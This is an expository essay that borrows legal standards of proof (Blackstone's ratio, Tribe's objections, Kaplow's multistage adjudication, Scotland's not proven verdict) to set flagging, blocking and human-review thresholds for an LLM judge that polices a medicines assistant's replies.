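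Ranking the four outcomes is not enough to set a threshold. Laurence Tribe, a law professor, illustrated this in his 1971 critique of Kaplan's method with a juror who gives a value of 1 to convicting a guilty person, 2/3 to acquitting an innocent one, 1/2 to acquitting a guilty one and 0 to convicting an innocent one. Like most people, she regards a false conviction as the worst outcome. But the cost of each error is the difference in value between it and the correct verdict, which is 2/3 for a false conviction and 1/2 for a false acquittal. Her threshold is therefore 4/7, or about 57 percent, barely above a preponderance. A high threshold requires a false conviction to cost much more than a false acquittal.

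Günther avoids this by arguing from a theory of just punishment. He gives correct acquittals and correct convictions the same value because they are equally just. False convictions and false acquittals are both unjust, but a false conviction is always worse because it also punishes somebody who doesn't deserve it. On these assumptions, the threshold is always above 50 percent.

### Blackstone's ten to one

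The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Many legal writers have turned this into a threshold of 10/11, or about 91 percent. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) point out that American courts refuse to define reasonable doubt but readily endorse numerical ratios like Blackstone's. They collect such statements from federal courts and the courts of all fifty states, treat them as estimates of the costs of the two errors, and urge courts to tell jurors the resulting percentage.

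The calculation is correct if ten to one is a cost ratio, meaning that one false conviction is as bad as ten false acquittals. (Blackstone wrote that ten escapes would be "better", so strictly his ratio is more than ten.) But people often read the maxim as an error ratio, meaning that courts should make ten false acquittals for every false conviction. DeKay showed that a threshold of 91 percent doesn't guarantee that error ratio. It can produce any ratio, including one with more false convictions than false acquittals, depending on how well the jury distinguishes guilty from innocent defendants and what proportion of defendants are guilty.

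The error ratio can be far from the cost ratio, as an invented example shows. A calibrated judge assigns a 5 percent probability of violation to 900 cases, 85 percent to 60 cases and 95 percent to 40 cases. A false flag costs 10 times as much as a false pass, so the threshold is 0.909. The system flags only the 40 cases at 95 percent, and 2 of those flags are false. It passes 45 violations in the 5 percent group and 51 in the 85 percent group, or 96 in total. It therefore makes 48 false passes for each false flag, although the cost ratio is 10 to 1.

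Suppose the same judge receives 1,000 different cases, half with a 95 percent probability of violation and half with a 1 percent probability. At the same threshold, the system flags 500 cases, 25 of them wrongly, and passes 5 violations. That is five false flags for each false pass, yet in both examples 5 percent of the flags are false. With a calibrated judge, a threshold of 0.909 guarantees that on average no more than about one flag in eleven is false, but it does not limit how many violations the system misses.

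A company that insisted on ten false passes for each false violation flag would have to treat identical evidence differently. In the first example, it could reach that ratio by flagging 32 of the 60 cases that were 85 percent likely to be violations and passing the other 28. If a false violation flag costs 10 and a false pass costs 1, the total cost would rise from 116 to about 137. In the second example, it would have to pass about 170 cases that were 95 percent likely to be violations.

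DeKay concludes that there is nothing wrong with probability thresholds, and that the mistake is to aim for a particular error ratio. Tribe took Harlan to mean that the criminal standard should ensure more false acquittals than false convictions. DeKay answers that Harlan claimed only that a lower standard would shift errors towards false convictions, which is true, and that he based the choice of standard on how bad each error is. By DeKay's account, the U.S. Supreme Court has mentioned both the ratio of the numbers of errors and the ratio of how bad they are, but has never equated the two. In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), for instance, it called a study's ten-to-one weighting of the two errors "perhaps not an unreasonable assumption".

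*The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) also rejects Blackstone's ratio as a way to set the criminal standard. It proposes comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with their risk of becoming the victim of someone who was falsely acquitted. The comparison suits the company's case because the same customers face both kinds of error. A customer who asks about her tablets may get a needless refusal today and a wrong dose next month, and she could say which she would rather avoid.

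### Estimating the costs

The company can begin by listing what each error does and to whom, and then decide which of those effects to count. Courts leave many out. Ligertwood notes that a judge in a car-accident case is supposed to ignore the defendant's wealth and insurance, although both greatly change how a verdict affects people. Günther counts only justice to the defendant and excludes the value of deterring other criminals. A company has to decide, for example, whether to count bad publicity from a false pass, and if so whether to weigh it as heavily as harm to a customer's health.

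Since only the ratio matters, nobody has to put a dollar price on a wrong dose. The company can ask its staff, pharmacists and customers how many people they would needlessly refuse in order to keep one from getting a personalised dose from the assistant. An answer of ten gives the threshold of 9.1 percent. The company can check this answer by asking whether they would send a reply with a 15 percent chance of breaking the rule. Someone who says "ten" and then "yes" has given inconsistent answers and needs to reconsider one.

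Tribe describes a more formal method, in which decision theorists offer a person a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, then change the odds until the person has no preference. Tribe's juror, for instance, gave the acquittal of an innocent person a value of 2/3 because she was as happy to see that acquittal for certain as to take a two-thirds chance of the best outcome and a one-third chance of the worst. The method is precise, but few people have a settled opinion about such gambles.

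Choosing between results that the judge can deliver may be easier. Tribe sketched a version of this in which a lawmaker starts from a system that convicts 60 percent of the guilty and 1 percent of the innocent, and would accept convicting 1.5 percent of the innocent to convict 65 percent of the guilty. After many such comparisons, the lawmaker picks the best combination that real courts can achieve.

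With the 1,000 replies about medicines, the company can catch 32 of the 68 violations while blocking 8 of the 932 harmless replies, or it can catch 50 violations while blocking 50 harmless replies. The stricter option catches 18 more violations and blocks 42 more harmless replies, or about 2.3 for each extra violation. Anyone who thinks that a personalised dose is more than 2.3 times as bad as a needless refusal should prefer the stricter option.

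Existing scales can also help measure how bad an error is. Günther bases the severity of a false conviction on the sentence it would lead to. For illustration, he counts every three years in prison as one unit. A Dutch court can impose 30 years for murder, which makes a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal and gives a threshold of 91 percent. In Dutch law, shoplifting carries up to four years and a fine, which gives a ratio of about 1.35 and a threshold of about 57 percent. The ranking of the two crimes is sensible, but the percentages depend on the choice of three years. If one year were a unit, the threshold for murder would be 97 percent. A company that paid customers compensation for its mistakes could use the amounts as a similar scale, but it would also have to justify them.

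Tribe worried about who estimates the costs of the two errors. The voters a lawmaker most wants to please may run little risk of a false accusation themselves, so they would tolerate too many false convictions of others. Similarly, a wrong dose can bring a company a lawsuit, while a needless refusal mostly harms the customer, so a company that considered only its own losses would probably block too much.

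Such estimates will often be wrong by a factor of two or more. The table shows where the threshold should have been if the true cost ratio was half or double the company's estimate.

| Estimated cost ratio | Threshold, percent | If the true ratio is half | If the true ratio is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 4.8 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 83.3 | 95.2 |

The threshold moves most when the two errors are about equally bad. A wrong threshold does harm only in cases that lie between it and the right one, and in many of those the two choices are nearly equally bad. In the medicine example, every threshold above 2 percent and up to 30 percent blocks the same 100 replies, so the company would make the same decisions whether it thought a false pass was 3 times or 40 times as bad as a false violation flag. The company should therefore find out how many replies its estimate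 of this ratio affects before it spends much effort refining the estimate.

The company does need an estimate of both costs. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, using the same formula as Kaplan. In one case, a model must decide whether to give a struggling student extra support. Unneeded support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is again 0.091. A second version replaces the cost of unneeded support with an irrelevant sentence. The threshold then can't be calculated, and the correct response is to name the missing cost and make no decision. A company that knows what a wrong dose could lead to, but has never estimated what its refusals cost, can't calculate a threshold either. Referring doubtful replies to a human reviewer is a third choice, with its own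 cost, that the formula leaves out.

### Tribe's objection to pricing wrongful verdicts

Tribe doubted that a wrongful verdict does a fixed amount of harm, because how bad a false conviction is depends on how it came about. A lynching and a mistaken conviction after a fair trial both punish an innocent person, but the lynching is worse. He thought it worse to convict an innocent person whose apparent probability of guilt had barely exceeded the threshold than one who had seemed almost certainly guilty. The harm of the error would then depend on *p*, and Tribe argued that there might be no single threshold.

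DeKay answers the mathematical part of this. Suppose, as Tribe did, that as the probability of guilt *p* rises, the cost of a false conviction falls linearly and the cost of a false acquittal rises linearly. Acquitting then has the lower expected cost at *p* = 0, and convicting does at *p* = 1. The difference between the two expected costs is quadratic in *p* and has opposite signs at 0 and 1, so it crosses zero exactly once in between, which gives a single threshold. There is still only one threshold if the costs change nonlinearly in the same directions, because the expected cost of convicting still falls as *p* rises and that of acquitting still rises.

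The threshold changes if the cost of wrongly closing an account depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose this cost falls steadily from 10 when the evidence is negligible to 6 when it is overwhelming, while a false pass always costs 1. The threshold is then about 87 percent, compared with 90.9 percent if a wrongful closure always costs 10.

Tribe also objected to asking jurors to decide how bad it would be to wrongly convict the particular person in front of them. A juror who hopes the defendant is guilty, because she dislikes the thought of an innocent person going through a trial, may let that hope affect both her view of the evidence and her choice of standard. Tribe proposed that lawmakers set the standard for all trials in advance. DeKay adopts this proposal, and the Supreme Court required the same in *Santosky*. With language models, too, the threshold may need to be set separately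 from the judgment of the evidence. The small models that Yamin and colleagues tested changed their stated probabilities once the prompt mentioned costs, although the evidence had not changed.

Tribe's moral objection is harder to answer with algebra. Jurors who convict at a 95 percent probability of guilt knowingly accept a one in twenty chance that the defendant is innocent. Tribe allowed that society must tolerate some wrongful convictions, but he distinguished a system that makes mistakes while trying to make none from one that tells juries to aim for a certain rate of them. He thought that publicly calculating such a rate would weaken the commitment to treating defendants as people whose rights can't be traded away. Even his own method for lawmakers troubled him for this reason, and he also feared that easily measured costs would crowd out the rest.

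One reply is that the risk remains even if a court declines to name a number. Tribe accepted this but, like Chief Justice Niall, thought that what a court proclaims still matters. The two sides disagree about whether a trial should also express respect for the accused, even if that makes it somewhat less candid. Tribe's argument, like Niall's, has little force when a verdict only blocks a reply. Closing an account is closer to a conviction because the company is treating the customer as a wrongdoer. She could reasonably object to being told that the company had planned for a certain number of innocent people like her to lose their accounts.

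The formula can also produce results that people find unjust. Ligertwood describes a defendant accused of one burglary during a spate of them. If he committed them all, acquitting him would do great harm. If he is innocent, a jury might think that a conviction would do little harm to an unemployed man with a bad record. The formula would then let the jury convict on slight evidence, which the law has never allowed. Ross points out that if murderers reoffended often and long sentences deterred others, the formula could set a lower standard for murder than for petty theft, which he calls perverse. Ross and Günther both prevent this by not letting the danger of a false acquittal lower the standard.

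For blocking replies, the result that Ross rejects is right. The more dangerous the medicine, the less evidence the company should need to withhold a dose, because blocking prevents harm and punishes no one. For closing accounts, the company has good reason to follow Ross and Günther. It could leave any benefit of making an example of someone out of the calculation, and it could treat a closure as no less serious when the customer has already had several replies blocked. The formula also ignores how customers and staff change their behaviour once they learn the threshold, which is Kaplow's main objection to setting standards this way.

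## Setting the default verdict, the action thresholds and the range for human review

The cost formula assumes that the judge has a sound estimate of the probability that each reply is a violation, and that the company has only two options. In practice, the judge may see only part of a conversation, and the company may have several ways to respond to a doubtful reply and can also ask a person to decide.

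### Who loses when evidence is missing or balanced

A default verdict is the verdict that stands unless the evidence overturns it. In a criminal trial the default is acquittal, because the law presumes the defendant innocent. If the prosecutor brings no evidence, the defendant goes free without proving anything. In *Scottish jury research*, a Scottish Government study of mock juries, the mistaken belief that the accused should prove their innocence came up relatively often.

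Some regulation starts from the opposite default. A manufacturer can't sell a new prescription medicine in the United States until it has shown the regulator that the medicine is safe and effective. For dietary supplements, the government has to prove that a product is unsafe. One reason to make the manufacturer prove safety is that an unsafe medicine can kill people. Another is that the manufacturer can run trials and its customers can't. Someone falsely accused of theft, by contrast, may have no evidence except their own word.

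In the United States, a veteran who claims compensation for an injury has to connect it to military service. If the evidence for and against the connection is in approximate balance, the Department of Veterans Affairs must decide in the veteran's favour, whereas a plaintiff in an ordinary civil suit would lose. Norman Gilbert claimed that he had hurt his back in 1956 when he fell while carrying a machine gun in Korea. The board that heard his claim denied it and held that the rule on balanced evidence did not apply. In 1990 a federal court compared the rule to sandlot baseball, where a tie goes to the runner, and sent the case back because the board had not explained its reasoning.

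The same rule applies even when no official records exist, particularly if the injury allegedly happened in combat, where soldiers can hardly be expected to keep them. But it does not help a veteran whose claim rests on speculation or a remote possibility.

AI developers sometimes choose a protective default when they assess their own models. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI therefore acted before it had established that Astra was at the critical level, and it placed the model at that level in September.

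People at OpenAI made this decision, but their wording raises the same problem as an automated verdict. Testers can almost never prove that a capability is absent, so "cannot rule out", taken literally, would apply to nearly every advanced model. A developer that uses the phrase still has to decide how improbable the capability must be before lifting restrictions. If missing a dangerous capability were 99 times as bad as restricting a harmless model, the cost formula would set that threshold at 1 percent.

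The company with the medicines assistant needs a default for replies whose conversation its system failed to store. If it knows nothing else about such a reply, its best estimate of *p* is the share of all replies that break the rule. In the earlier example that share was 6.8 percent, below the blocking threshold of 9.1 percent, so the reply would go out. But replies with missing records may differ from the rest. Systems often cut off the longest conversations, and those may be the ones in which customers mention their weight and kidney results. The company can recover and label a sample of these replies to estimate how many break the rule. If the share is 15 percent, for example, it should block them by default.

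The default also depends on the action. Both 6.8 and 15 percent are far below the 90.9 percent that the company required for closing an account, so it should never close an account because of a missing record.

The system flags a reply whose violation probability is exactly at the threshold, which at 50 percent is the opposite of the civil default. In principle this doesn't matter, because flagging and passing have the same expected cost at the threshold. In practice it can matter, because a language model may give round numbers and the cost estimates are rough. If 80 of 1,000 replies come back at exactly 50 percent, the choice between "above 50" and "at or above 50" determines whether all 80 are flagged.

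### The weight of evidence

A judge may give a probability of 50 percent because it is missing part of the conversation or because the whole conversation is ambiguous. Suppose the judge sees only the end of a conversation, in which the assistant tells a customer to take two tablets tonight. She may have asked what the leaflet recommends, or she may have given her weight and kidney results and asked for her own dose. The judge can't tell which, so it answers 50 percent. In another case, the judge sees the whole conversation. The customer gave her weight early on and later asked about the leaflet, and "two tablets" could be either a dose for her weight or the leaflet's recommendation. The judge again answers 50 percent, but there is no more of the conversation to read.

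In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes used the word "weight" for the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability. More evidence can raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight. A calibration check doesn't measure weight. If a judge assigns a 50 percent probability of violation to a set of truncated conversations and a set of complete ones, and half of each set turn out to be violations, the judge is calibrated on both, although it had less evidence for the truncated ones.

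If the company had to act at once, it should treat both replies alike, since the expected costs depend only on *p*. If a false violation flag costs 1 and a false pass costs 10, it should block both, at an expected cost of 0.5 each. But the value of waiting differs. Suppose that reading the missing messages would move the truncated case to 95 percent half of the time and to 5 percent the other half. At 95 percent the company would block the reply, at an expected cost of 0.05. At 5 percent it would send the reply, at an expected cost of 0.5. The average is 0.275, a saving of 0.225, so the company should read the missing messages if doing so costs less than that. For the complete conversation, the saving is zero.

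Missing evidence can matter even when the probability is high. Suppose a truncated record gives a 95 percent probability that an account should be closed, above the threshold of 90.9 percent. Closing a customer's account by mistake counts as a loss of 10, so acting now has an expected loss of 0.5. If the rest of the record would remove all doubt nine times in ten and lower the probability to 50 percent otherwise, reading it first would cut the expected loss to 0.05. The customer could also fairly complain that the company had exposed her to a risk that a few minutes' reading would have reduced. For serious actions, the company should therefore require a complete record as well as a high probability. It doesn't have to rely on the judge to check completeness, because its own software can detect a truncated conversation.

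### A threshold for each action

The law allows action on a suspicion before guilt is proved, and each step from a brief stop through arrest and jail before trial to a conviction has its own standard. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the lowest of these in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), when it upheld a police officer's brief stop and search of a person on less than probable cause. For jail before trial, some courts require a substantial probability, a standard that the District of Columbia Court of Appeals has described as meaningfully higher than probable cause. What an officer learns during a stop may justify an arrest, and *Legal Standards By The Numbers* notes that people often describe suspicion as "ripening" into probable cause.

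A company can loosely match its actions to these steps. Logging a reply for a later check resembles an officer's note of something she saw. Asking for more evidence resembles the brief stop, because it interrupts someone to learn more. Blocking a reply resembles an arrest, because it stops something before a final judgment. Closing the account is closest to a conviction.

The company can find a threshold for each action by using the cost formula to compare taking that action with not taking it. The costs in the table are invented, and those for blocking and closing come from the earlier examples. The table also includes an intermediate sanction, in which a pharmacist, instead of the assistant, answers all of the customer's questions for a week. The last column applies the thresholds to the same 1,000 replies (900 at 2 percent, 60 at 30 percent and 40 at 80 percent).

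| Action | Cost of acting when the rule was kept | Cost of not acting when the rule was broken | Threshold, percent | Replies affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the reply | 0.01 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Block the reply | 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 100 |
| Pharmacist only for a week | 3 | 2 | 60.0 | 40 |
| Close the account | 10 | 1 | 90.9 | 0 |

These costs depend on one another. For instance, if the company stopped blocking replies, the cost of leaving a violator's account open would rise and the threshold for closing it would fall. The cost of a needless log may also exceed 0.01 for conversations about someone's health.

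Courts review a stop or an arrest based on the facts the officer knew at the time. A company that wants to check its automated judge fairly has to do the same, so it should store exactly what the judge received, along with the violation probability and the action.

The table leaves out asking for more evidence because that option has no single threshold. Its value depends on whether the answer could change what the company does. At 0.1 percent the company will send the reply whatever it learns, and at 99.9 percent it will block the reply, so asking is almost pointless at either extreme but worthwhile somewhere in between.

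### Whether later stages should demand more proof

Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, argues that the required proof should not always rise from one stage of a case to the next, contrary to what lawyers commonly assume. In a U.S. civil suit, the judge can dismiss an implausible complaint at the start, or end the case before trial if the evidence the parties have gathered would not let a reasonable jury find for the plaintiff. Under the usual assumption, the plaintiff should need more proof to survive the second decision than the first, and more again to win at trial.

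At an early stage, the judge can end the case or let it continue. Continuing produces information and makes it more likely that a wrongdoer will face a penalty. But it also costs money and burdens people who did nothing wrong, and that burden may discourage harmless conduct. Kaplow points out that an investigation can ruin lives even when it finds nothing.

The more a court already knows, the less it is likely to learn from another round of evidence. This weakens the case for continuing and supports the usual view that the standard of proof should rise at each stage. But each completed stage also leaves less expense ahead, which strengthens the case for continuing, and after a trial no expense remains. Kaplow concludes that it may take stronger evidence to justify holding a trial than to win one, and concedes that this may seem jarring.

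Suppose, for example, that a company may not close an account without an investigation, and that wrongly closing an account and wrongly leaving it open are equally bad. An investigation nearly always settles the matter but costs 0.7 times as much as either error. At a violation probability of 60 percent, the company should not investigate, because it would spend 0.7 to avoid an expected loss of about 0.6. It should investigate only above about 70 percent. But if an investigation ends inconclusively at 60 percent, the company should close the account, because the cost of investigating is already spent and leaving the account open is more likely to be an error than closing it.

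The strictness of one stage also affects how strict the others should be. A lenient early screen lets many weak cases through, which is a reason to be stricter later. But a very strict final stage is not always a reason to be lenient earlier, because most of the cases sent on would fail anyway. For example, if the pharmacists who review a company's requests to close accounts reject almost all of them, sending more requests would mostly waste their time.

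Kaplow finds that the best rule for an early stage does not reduce to a target probability. In the mathematical version, *Optimal Multistage Adjudication*, it is a different kind of rule from the one for imposing liability at the end. A company therefore can't decide when to investigate by lowering its sanction threshold by a fixed amount. It has to estimate what the investigation would cost and how often it would change the outcome.

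The order of the steps matters too. A doctor usually begins with a quick examination and lets each result guide the next step. Kaplow suggests that the steps that provide the most information for their cost should generally come first. For the dosing rule, software can fetch the missing part of a conversation for almost nothing, while a pharmacist's time is expensive, so the company should complete the record before asking a pharmacist.

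### When to send a reply to a person

Abstention means that the judge gives no verdict and the reply goes to further evidence or a human reviewer. Let *r* be the cost of one review, in the same units as the two errors, including the reviewer's time and the customer's wait. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. For a reply with violation probability *p*, the three choices then have these expected costs:

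- passing the reply costs *p* × C_FN,
- flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP,
- reviewing it costs *r*.

Review is cheaper than passing when *r* < *p* × C_FN, which means that *p* > *r* / C_FN. It is cheaper than flagging when *r* < (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which means that *p* < 1 − *r* / C_FP. The company should therefore send a reply to a reviewer when

*r* / C_FN < *p* < 1 − *r* / C_FP.

For blocking, a false positive (C_FP) costs 1 and a false negative (C_FN) costs 10. If a review costs 0.3, the lower limit for review is 0.3/10 = 0.03 and the upper limit is 1 − 0.3/1 = 0.70. The system passes replies with a violation probability below 3 percent, blocks those above 70 percent and sends the rest to a pharmacist. Of the 1,000 replies, the 60 at 30 percent go to review. Blocking them all would cost 42 in needless refusals, while reviewing them costs 18, so the total cost falls from 230 to 206.

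Most of the range lies above 9.1 percent, the blocking threshold without review, so the pharmacist will mainly release harmless replies that the system would otherwise have blocked. As the cost of a review, *r*, rises, the range shrinks from both ends. It closes at the old threshold when *r* reaches C_FP × C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN), which is about 0.91 here.

The same calculation shows which replies to review first when pharmacists are scarce. At 10 percent, the best choice without review is to block the reply, at an expected cost of 0.9, so a review saves 0.6. At 50 percent, blocking has an expected cost of 0.5, so a review saves only 0.2. Reviewers should therefore start with replies near 9.1 percent rather than those near 50 percent, where the judge is least certain.

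For closing accounts, the costs are reversed. Reviewing a customer's whole history might also take longer, so suppose a review costs 0.5. The range for human review then runs from 50 to 95 percent. No account in the example reached the threshold for automatic closure, so all 68 violators kept their accounts. With review, the 40 cases at 80 percent go to a person, who would find the 32 violations among them, and the total cost falls from 68 to 56. Human review partly solves the problem that Chief Justice Burger saw in a standard too high for the available evidence, because the reviewer can add evidence.

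Reviewers make mistakes, however, and the range is very sensitive to them. Suppose that the pharmacist misses one violation in ten and wrongly blocks one harmless reply in ten. The expected cost of a review is no longer 0.3 but

0.3 + *p* × 0.1 × 10 + (1 − *p*) × 0.1 × 1 = 0.4 + 0.9*p*.

The range then runs from about 4 to 32 percent, instead of from 3 to 70. The upper limit falls because a false pass is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, and the pharmacist may wrongly pass a reply sent for review. At 50 percent, blocking the reply is now better than sending it to the pharmacist. A company needs to measure its reviewers' errors to know where its review range should end.

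Human review also helps only if the reviewer has information or expertise that the judge lacks. A pharmacist given the same truncated conversation, for example, can do little to recover the missing half.

A system that can abstain also needs a default, because a pharmacist may not be available at three in the morning and the system must decide whether to send the reply while the customer waits for review. Given the costs for blocking, it should hold back replies above 9.1 percent and send those between 3 and 9.1 percent, as it would without human review.

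### Abstaining while limiting the error rate

The cost formula for review needs a calibrated probability. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, August 2026) presents a method that sets a limit on the error rate instead. The judges in the study decide whether another model has answered a factual question correctly, without seeing the right answer.

The judge first gives a verdict from what it learned in training. The system calculates the judge's uncertainty from the probabilities the judge assigned to the possible verdicts. If the uncertainty is below one limit, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. It accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is below a second limit and otherwise abstains. Badshah and colleagues intended the remaining cases for human review but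 did not carry out that review.

The system sets the two limits using cases with known answers. For each pair of limits, it counts how many verdicts it would have accepted and how many of those were wrong. Because a small sample can understate the true error rate, it uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to calculate how high that rate could plausibly be, at 95 percent confidence. If 5 of 100 accepted verdicts were wrong, the true rate could be as high as about 10 percent. With no errors, it takes 59 accepted verdicts to show that the rate is below 5 percent. The system picks the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this upper bound below the company's chosen maximum.

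Badshah and colleagues tested this with four fairly small judge models on 2,000 questions from each of four sets. In every combination, the average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the maximum. Web search let the system accept many more verdicts. With a maximum error rate of 20 percent, it raised the share of verdicts accepted from one judge from 7 to 82 percent on a set of real search queries. When they repeated the searches about three months later on two of the sets, many of the pages had changed, but the old limits still worked.

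With a strict maximum of 5 percent, no judge could give a verdict on more than 2 percent of the cases in the hardest set, which contains questions that require several facts. Retrieving evidence made the judge less sure in 14 to 29 percent of cases. The formal proof covers only a pair of limits fixed in advance, but the method searches many pairs and picks the best, so Badshah and colleagues also report a more cautious version that corrects for the search. None of the tests involved rules or compliance.

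The method's main weakness for a company with unequal error costs is that it counts every wrong verdict the same. Suppose the company applied it to the 1,000 replies with a maximum error rate of 10 percent, and the judge chose whichever verdict it rated more probable. The judge would pass 960 replies and flag 40, with 36 false passes and 8 false violation flags. Because this error rate of 4.4 percent is below the maximum, the system would accept every verdict and send nothing to a pharmacist. The cost would be 368, compared with 206 for the range from 3 to 70 percent.

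The measure of uncertainty has the same defect. It treats a reply with a 10 percent probability of violation the same as one with a 90 percent probability, because the verdict is equally certain in both cases, whereas the cost formula sends the first reply to a pharmacist and blocks the second.

The company could adapt the method by setting a maximum error rate for each verdict. The cost formula suggests at most 3 percent violations among the passes and at most 30 percent harmless replies among the flags. In the example, the 900 replies at 2 percent would meet the limit for passes, but adding the 60 replies at 30 percent would raise the share of violations to 3.75 percent, so those 60 would go to review. The 40 flags, 8 of them harmless, would meet their limit. This matches the result of the cost formula, but a limit on the average could allow a few risky replies to pass among many safe ones.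 The company would also need about 1,000 labelled passes to show with 95 percent confidence that a group with 2 percent violations is under the 3 percent limit.

Overall accuracy can hide the same difference between two judges. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared a cheap model called Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on deciding whether a document supported each of 495 claims. Averaged over supported and unsupported claims, their accuracy was almost identical, at 73.3 percent for Jev and 73.8 percent for Astra. But Jev approved 23.2 percent of the unsupported claims and Astra approved 14.1 percent, which makes Astra the better judge for a company that fears false passes.

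Do Rosario and Atef, who work for the chatbot company CustomGPT.ai, also tried a form of abstention in which Jev passed its doubtful cases to Astra. This matched Astra's accuracy at about a third of the cost, but passing on the same share of cases at random did just as well. Abstention depends on separating a judge's correct verdicts from its mistakes, and Jev's probability was worse at this than at separating supported claims from unsupported ones. The sample was small, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from using Jev's probability to choose the cases. A company can run the same comparison before it relies on its judge to choose which cases a person reviews.

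### Scotland's third verdict

Until recently, Scottish criminal courts had a verdict that looks like abstention. A jury could find the accused guilty, not guilty or "not proven". The last two had the same legal effect, acquitting the accused and ending the case, and no statute defined the difference between them.

In the 32 mock juries that had the option, jurors rarely discussed what "not proven" meant, and those who did were often confused. Some wrongly believed that the state could try the accused again after "not proven" but not after "not guilty". Jurors still tended to use the two acquittals differently. Those who favoured "not guilty" usually thought the accused was innocent or a witness was lying, while those who favoured "not proven" usually thought the evidence fell short or were unable to choose between two accounts. The latter group also expected a "not proven" verdict to leave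 a stigma.

The "not proven" option may also have reduced the number of jurors willing to convict. More individual jurors favoured acquittal when it was available, both before and after they deliberated. Whole juries' verdicts did not differ significantly, but the Scottish Government study had too few juries to make a significant difference likely.

The Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*, passed on 17 September 2025, abolished the not proven verdict. The change applies to new trials from 1 January 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*. From the same day, a conviction requires ten of the 15 jurors, or two-thirds, instead of a simple majority of eight. The Law Society of Scotland had argued for keeping the verdict as a safeguard against miscarriages of justice. Its *Concerns remain as new era begins with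 not proven abolition* (2025) attributes the larger majority to such concerns, but notes that England and Wales still require unanimity or something close to it.

A critic quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Lawyers oppose abolition of 'not proven' verdict* thought Scotland should have dropped "not guilty" as a jury verdict instead, reasoning that the only question at trial is whether the prosecution has proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The jury would answer "proven" or "not proven", and the court would record the result as guilty or not guilty.

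After a "not proven" verdict, nobody gathered more evidence or looked at the case again, so it was not abstention in the sense used here. A company would recreate that verdict if it let its judge answer "unclear" and then sent the reply anyway. The answer would have the same effect as a pass, except that it might leave a suspicion on the customer's record. If "unclear" leads to a review, the company should measure the judge's errors again after adding the option, because the mock-juror results suggest that some flags, as well as some passes, would become "unclear".

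A simpler way for the company to keep the distinction that Scottish jurors wanted to draw is to store the violation probability with every pass. A reply that passed at 2.9 percent has the same consequence for the customer as one that passed at 0.1 percent, but staff who check old verdicts for mistakes should start with the 2.9 percent reply.

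## Separating doubt about the facts from doubt about the rule

When part of a conversation is missing, as in the earlier example, a language-model judge might put the probability of a violation at 80 percent because it cannot determine whether the assistant worked out a dose for the customer. It might give the same figure for a different reason when the conversation is complete. Suppose a customer says that she is 74 and has weak kidneys and asks how many tablets to take, and the assistant answers, "Take the usual amount." The facts are clear, but it is uncertain whether that answer counts as a personalised dose under the rule. Perhaps 80 out of a hundred careful people who read the rule would say that it does.

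The truncated record creates doubt about the facts, which the missing text would settle. More evidence about the conversation cannot remove the doubt created by "Take the usual amount", because that doubt is about the rule.

### How courts treat the two doubts

Courts apply standards of proof to doubt about the facts. Justice Breyer stressed this in a separate opinion in *Microsoft v. i4i*, a patent case. He wrote that the clear and convincing standard applied to questions of fact, and not to what the legal tests for a patent mean or how they apply to settled facts. A judge answers those legal questions by studying the statute's wording and purpose and earlier decisions, and she can rule without being 75 percent sure of her answer.

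Under the rule of lenity, courts read a criminal statute in the defendant's favour if it is still ambiguous after they have tried to interpret it. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a jury had convicted William McBoyle of taking a stolen airplane across state lines. The statute covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and any other self-propelled vehicle that doesn't run on rails. An airplane arguably fits those words, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Holmes reasoned that "vehicle" made people think of something that moves on land, and that the law should give people fair warning in language they understand. Courts also defend lenity on the ground that legislatures, not judges, should decide what is a crime.

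Lenity and reasonable doubt both favour the defendant, but reasonable doubt concerns the facts and lenity concerns the meaning of the statute. A court can be certain of everything a defendant did and still acquit him because the statute may not forbid it. Courts treat lenity as a last resort, so a defendant can't win merely by suggesting a second way to read the statute.

U.S. courts strike down a law as "void for vagueness" if it gives people too little guidance or invites arbitrary enforcement. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) describe this doctrine in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* and suggest that developers who write rules for AI models could reject overly vague rules in the same way.

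### Why a 50 percent cut-off suits facts better than law

In *Problems with Probability*, Casey and Niblett argue that what a civil court should do with an AI system's 80 percent prediction depends on what the system predicted. In their example, a cyclist called Pattie is injured swerving to avoid a car speeding the wrong way down a street, and she sues a delivery company for a million dollars. She remembers nothing, and a camera caught only grainy images of the licence plate. Software estimates an 80 percent chance that the car belonged to Xavier, one of the company's drivers, and a 20 percent chance that it belonged to someone unconnected to the company.

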